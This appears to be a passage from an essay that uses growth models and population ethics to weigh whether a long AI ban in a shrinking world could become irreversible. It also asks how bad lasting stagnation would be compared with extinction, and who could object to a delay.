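The ability to make advanced chips is harder to recover. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and a factory that uses them can cost more than $20 billion. That expense makes sense only with a large market. In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) argue that a flourishing far future depends on a complex global economy surviving the next few centuries. The chip industry is a good example of what such an economy makes possible.

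However, the market would stay large for a long time. Suppose income per person grows by 1 percent a year until the population peaks, and that afterwards the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and income per person follows Jones's semi-endogenous model. The world economy would remain bigger than today's until the 2120s if the population peaks at 9 billion in 2056, and until about 2200 if it peaks at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Today's economy supports today's chip industry, so an economy of the same size could probably keep making chips as good as today's, though it might not pay for better ones.

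A ban on AI could shrink the market for advanced chips sooner, because AI companies are among the biggest buyers. A war that destroyed a handful of factories could do far more damage than either, and a smaller population would have fewer engineers to rebuild them.

An ageing research workforce is a smaller problem. If people do research from age 25 to 65, half of researchers are under 45 in a constant population, compared with 45 percent in a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year and 40 percent in one that shrinks by 2 percent a year. Acemoglu and colleagues also found faster productivity growth where birth rates had been lower, so a shortage of young people has not so far stopped countries from adopting new technology.

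### What would survive a delay

Trained models are files, and anyone can copy them at almost no cost. A model that exists when a ban begins can still explain mathematics or write code a century later if somebody keeps the file and a computer that can run it. In that respect, AI preserves skills better than a retired engineer does. If the ban allowed people to use existing models, those models could also help train new specialists.

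Computers usually wear out within a decade or so of heavy use. But many more factories can make older kinds of chips than can make the newest ones. If the most advanced factories closed, people could run the same models on larger numbers of slower chips, though they would pay more for electricity.

Other research would also continue through most kinds of delay, but a ban that covered computer hardware would leave more work to do afterwards. The loss of ability would therefore matter most in the scenario Scott Alexander worries about, where regulation slows progress in hardware and algorithms for decades.

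Research has also revived after long neglect. Most computer scientists lost interest in neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, during the 1970s and again in the 1990s. A small number kept working on them, and the field advanced quickly when faster chips and more data arrived. After a worldwide ban there might be no such group, but researchers who resumed the work would have far better records to start from.

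### When a delay could no longer be undone

We can add lost knowledge to the earlier calculation of how long a ban could last before AI was out of reach. Let E be the research effort that AI still needs when the population starts to fall, and L the effort needed to recover what people forget during the ban. Both are in years' worth of the whole world's research at the peak. After T years of decline with no progress on AI, people can no longer build it if

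E + L ≥ e^(−ληT) ÷ (λη)

The right-hand side is all the research that the shrinking population will do from then on. The table shows the longest ban after which people could still build AI, if AI needs ten more years' worth of effort, λ is 1 and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year.

| Effort needed to recover lost knowledge (L) | Longest reversible ban, from the start of the decline |
|---|---|
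| 0 | 230 years |
| 20 years' worth | 120 years |
| 40 years' worth | 69 years |
| 60 years' worth | 36 years |
| 90 years' worth | none |

The larger losses in the table are extreme. If 2 percent of the world's researchers had worked on AI for seventy years, their total effort would equal only 1.4 years of work by all of them. Recovering the chip industry would take more effort, but a loss that would take all researchers twenty years to recover is hard to imagine unless much of industrial civilisation had also collapsed.

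For a delay to be irreversible, all of the following would have to be true.

- Low fertility lasts for centuries, including among groups that now have many children. Evidence for this would be completed fertility below 2.1 among the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox, or so many of their children leaving that the groups stop growing.
- The delay covers the whole world and lasts for decades at least. A treaty with no end date would be a warning sign, especially if it was still in force when the people who trained today's models had retired.
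- AI still needs a great deal of research, or people forget a great deal during the ban. Years of heavy spending without better research agents would suggest the first. Repeated failures to restart abandoned technologies, with money and good records available, would suggest the second.
- The AI systems that already exist cannot make up for the missing researchers. If research budgets shifted towards AI and discoveries still slowed in line with the number of scientists, that would be evidence of this.

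These conditions are correlated. A longer ban makes people forget more, and a war or political collapse could prolong a ban and also destroy chip factories. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore understate the risk.

Evidence on E will come first, because researchers can measure every few months how much of their work AI can do. Completed fertility takes decades to observe, and nobody will know how much people forget during a long ban until one has happened. Governments could learn something about L beforehand by paying a team that had never trained a large model to build one from published records alone. If the team succeeded within a few years, retirements during a ban would matter much less.

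## How bad lasting stagnation would be, and for whom

In the basic models, nobody becomes poorer as the population falls, and income per person settles above today's level. Anyone who calls this a catastrophe therefore has to explain what people lose. In his discussion of Jones's paper, Samuel Kortum said he felt wistful imagining the last million people on Earth, but wasn't sure he cared that they would be only 2.7 times richer than us. He asked whether anything was wrong with the stagnant outcome at all.

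### Lives that never happen

On the total view in population ethics, a future is as good as the sum of the well-being of everyone who lives in it, so the main loss from an Empty Planet is the people who never exist. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year from 10 billion will live a total of a trillion person-years from then on, or about 12 billion lifetimes of 85 years. A constant population of 10 billion would live a trillion person-years in a century, and a hundred times as many in 10,000 years.

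Geruso and Spears (2023) hope that a vast number of excellent lives will be lived in the future. They point out that a few centuries of the birth rates now normal for most of humanity would be enough to close off that possibility, even without a plague or apocalypse.

The missing people would also have been the richest. If λ is 1, a constant population reaches the shrinking population's income ceiling after a hundred years, so everyone who lived later would be better off than anybody in the shrinking world. This weakens a standard objection to the total view, that it favours huge numbers of barely tolerable lives, because the lives at stake here would be better than ours. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, illustrates the objection with 100 people who each have a happiness of 100. Adding 20,000 people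 with a happiness of 1 raises the total more than doubling the happiness of the original 100 does.

Jones's planner takes a position between caring about total and average well-being. In the version Jones works through, well-being at any moment is

ε × log N + log c

where c is consumption per person. If ε were 1, the planner would care about total consumption, and if it were 0, only about consumption per person. Jones's value of 0.26 makes halving the population as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by about 16 percent. In the semi-endogenous example with a 1 percent decline, this measure rises for about fifty years, falls back to its starting level after about 155, and goes on falling.

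The planner still accepts stagnation, partly because Jones assumes the planner discounts the future by 1.1 percent a year. At that rate, well-being five centuries from now counts for 0.4 percent as much as well-being today. Kortum suggested changing the planner's preferences if stagnation seems wrong. If ε is 0.30, or the discount rate is 0.97 percent, the planner in Jones's model chooses a growing population however late the planner takes over. Because such small changes reverse the result, the planner's choice is weak evidence that stagnation is acceptable.

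### People who will exist anyway

Many people doubt that failing to create a happy person harms anybody. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist whatever we do. The loss from stagnation is then the income and inventions that these people miss.

A 1 percent population decline would lower incomes modestly. Someone born when the decline begins would have an income about 4 percent lower, averaged over 85 years, than in a constant population. For someone born a century later, the loss would be about 15 percent.

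### Progress per year or per life

A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Robin Hanson should measure innovation per person-year, not per calendar year, because that is what a person who didn't know when in history they would live should want more of. If a demon slowed the whole universe to half speed, productivity would take twice as long to rise by 5 percent, but nobody would be worse off. A smaller population finds fewer ideas each year, but fewer people live through that year.

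*Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, by the economist Kevin Kuruc (2024), formalizes this using Jones's idea production function with λ set to 1. Knowledge then depends only on the number of person-years people have lived, so the hundred-billionth person-year comes with the same technology however many people are alive at once. A larger population reaches that person-year sooner. The next table shows this for two populations of 10 billion, with β at 3 and initial growth of 1 percent.

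| Person-years lived from the start | Income per person (multiple of start) | Years taken, constant population | Years taken, 1% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 1.21 | 25 | 29 |
| 500 billion | 1.36 | 50 | 69 |
| 750 billion | 1.48 | 75 | 139 |
| 990 billion | 1.58 | 99 | 461 |

The economist Edmund Phelps wrote in 1968 that he would not halve the world's past population, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that we should expect a halved population to produce its Mozart later, with half as many people living through each year before he arrives. People alive now would still gain from more births, because they would see more progress in their own lifetimes, but people born later would lose.

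The result depends on λ being exactly 1 and on people never losing knowledge. A smaller population is better for each person if researchers duplicate each other's work, while a larger one is better if knowledge decays. With λ at 0.75, Kuruc finds that larger populations make individuals worse off if 0.1 percent of knowledge disappears each year, and better off if 0.3 percent does. Nobody can measure the rate precisely enough to tell which case applies.

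This is a good reply to the claim that slower growth in a shrinking world is bad for each person in it. It doesn't answer the total view, because the shrinking population will live at most a trillion person-years altogether.

Counting in person-years also doesn't justify deliberately delaying AI. A pause slows progress without reducing the number of people who live through it, so everyone alive during a ten-year pause lives those ten years without AI. But counting this way removes one demographic objection to delay, that a shrinking population makes a pause more harmful. In the earlier example, where AI needs fifty more years' worth of research, a ten-year delay made it arrive 21 years late. In person-years, the loss is slightly less than ten years of life for the original population, about the same as if the population weren't shrinking.

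Someone who cares about average well-being might therefore see no loss in stagnation, depending on which average they mean. If they average over everyone who ever lives, stagnation is a loss, because the missing people would have been richer than nearly everyone before them and so would have raised the average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves more generally that when a large number of other lives is already fixed, the average view ranks outcomes as if each extra life counted by how far its well-being exceeds the average of those lives. Some hundred billion mostly poor people have already lived, so the average view comes close to the total view here.

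### Staying longer in a dangerous period

MacAskill has a reason to fear stagnation that doesn't depend on the value of extra lives. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. According to A Happier World, a video series that summarises the book, a world stuck with 1920s technology would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. A world stuck at today's level would face engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons, and a catastrophe would become more likely the longer it stayed there.

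Suppose these dangers bring a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. The total risk is about 10 percent if people take a century to make themselves safe, and 63 percent if they take a thousand years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) supports the argument with a model in which faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. Richer societies also give up more for safety, so growth brings a period of low risk sooner.

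This argument is harder to apply to AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a speed-up across all technologies, and allow that it can raise the risk if the acceleration itself is dangerous. People who want to pause AI think that accelerating AI is dangerous. MacAskill's argument therefore supports general research more clearly than it supports building AI quickly. A Happier World's summary presents AI as both a possible way out of stagnation and a big risk.

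Whether a long stagnation is dangerous also depends on the source of the risk. *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2023) gives the example of an asteroid, whose timing doesn't depend on population. If history moves slowly, fewer people get to live before it hits. But the risk that a rogue individual uses a biological weapon grows with the number of people. If a 0.1 percent annual risk falls in line with a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year, the total risk over all future time is under 10 percent. The risk of nuclear war probably depends more on the number of hostile states than on the number of people, which makes it more like the asteroid. The paper cites a survey in which expert forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and specialists put it at 6 percent. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes at only 0.004 percent.

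In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption that the danger will pass. He argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century brought a 20 percent risk, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. Removing this century's risk is enormously valuable only if later centuries are much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect that they will be, but it depends on governments spending the extra wealth on safety.

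Other critics doubt that stagnation would happen. MacAskill writes that a shrinking world would be like Switzerland today trying to drive all technological progress alone. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that neither MacAskill nor Jones considers what would happen if much of the world had Switzerland's level of education. He also objects that MacAskill leaves out institutions and treats a growth model as a forecast. Better education can only delay stagnation, but a delay of a few generations would leave more time to deal with the dangers MacAskill has in mind.

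### The case for accepting a gentle decline

Supporters of degrowth, who think rich societies should stop expanding their economies, see little to fear in Jones's result, because people keep their incomes while taking up less of the planet. The review that attacks MacAskill's arithmetic also calls "stagnation" a loaded word. It argues that a society without economic growth can keep changing in many ways, and that the world needs lower birth rates. It also says societies should consider a moratorium on AI instead of assuming that somebody must build it.

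This view is reasonable about income, since few people would call a society a failure because its income stopped growing at 1.6 times today's level. The environmental benefit is smaller than it sounds. A smaller population would leave more room for other species, but Budolfson and colleagues found that it would hardly change the climate by 2200.

But the review's thought experiment doesn't support an Empty Planet. In World A, 20 billion people live at once and ruin everything. In World B, a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years. The review ranks World B higher because humanity lasts. In Jones's Empty Planet, a population shrinking by 1 percent a year falls from 10 billion to a million in about 920 years, then keeps falling instead of settling there. Anyone who values the survival of human communities should want the decline to stop somewhere.

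### Comparing stagnation with extinction

People could recover from stagnation if birth rates rose or somebody built AI later, which is likely according to the previous section, but they could not recover from extinction. How much this difference matters depends on the view one takes, as a simple example shows.

The table shows what probability of endless or temporary stagnation would be as bad as a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction. It assumes that a good future has 10 billion people for 10,000 years, with each year of life worth 3 points. In an endless stagnation, each year of life is worth 2 points and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year until nobody is left, after about 2,300 years. A temporary stagnation lasts 500 years, and then the good future resumes. Those 500 years are worth nothing under the total view, a deliberately harsh assumption, and 2 points per year of life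 under the average view. In either stagnation, people alive at the start lose a tenth of the value of their remaining lives.

| View | Endless stagnation | Temporary stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 1.0% | 20% |
| Average well-being in each year | 1.2% | 60% |
| Only people alive at the start | 10% | 10% |

On the total view, permanent stagnation is almost as bad as extinction, because it ends in extinction and nearly all the good lives that could have been lived are lost either way. Temporary stagnation is one-twentieth as bad. People who care only about those alive when stagnation begins would consider permanent stagnation no worse than temporary stagnation.

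MacAskill's argument makes a temporary stagnation look much worse. If the stagnation lasted 500 years, with a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, humanity would have a 39 percent chance of dying out before it recovered. On the total view, a 2.4 percent chance of such a stagnation is as bad as a 1 percent chance of extinction now.

Suppose a two-year worldwide pause lowers the chance of AI destroying the world from Scott Alexander's 20 percent to 18 percent, but has a 5 percent chance of turning into a lasting ban. The pause then raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. On the total view, the risk of a ban is as bad as losing 0.25 points if the stagnation is temporary and safe, 2.1 if it is temporary and as dangerous as MacAskill fears, and 5 if it never ends. So even with these invented figures, supporters of the total view can reject the pause only if they think the stagnation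 would probably be permanent or very dangerous. On the narrowest view, the risk of a ban is as bad as losing half a point, plus whatever people lose by waiting two years for AI.

The comparison changes if the population is already shrinking with no prospect of recovery. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a formula in which changing one number moves from the average view to the total view. With a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction and a 1 percent population decline, the formula values the expected future at about 91 years of present well-being on the total view and 1,000 on the average view. On the total view, people in such a world therefore have less to lose from extinction, unless they can first reverse the decline. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post with the same title as Thorstad's paper, mentions models by the economist Maya Eden in which restarting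 population growth can matter more than reducing the risk of extinction.

### Who could complain about a delay

Suppose governments delay AI for ten years and it turns out that AI would have been safe. People who were never born can't object to the delay, even if the total view counts their absence as a loss. People born several generations later would also struggle to object. A change that large affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most people in those generations would not have existed without the delay. If their lives are good, the delay didn't make them worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

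People alive during the delay have a much better case. Around 60 million people die each year, and some of those who died during the delay might have lived if AI had found a cure in time. But if officials had good reason to fear that AI could kill everyone, going ahead would have exposed those patients and everyone else to that danger. Similarly, patients who die waiting for an effective drug have lost a great deal, but the medicine regulator has not wronged them if the tests were necessary and took no longer than they had to. By that standard, a government that delays AI owes people an explanation and regular reviews of the delay, and should let them use existing AI systems.

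Poor countries could also object that they would have little say in either the delay or the risk. Schliesser accuses longtermists of claiming authority to legislate for humanity without its consent, and the same charge applies to companies that build dangerous AI without asking anyone. Much of what poor countries lack is technology that rich countries already have, so governments that imposed a delay could make up part of the loss by paying for schools in poor countries and opening their own markets. Poor countries could fairly blame them if they did neither.
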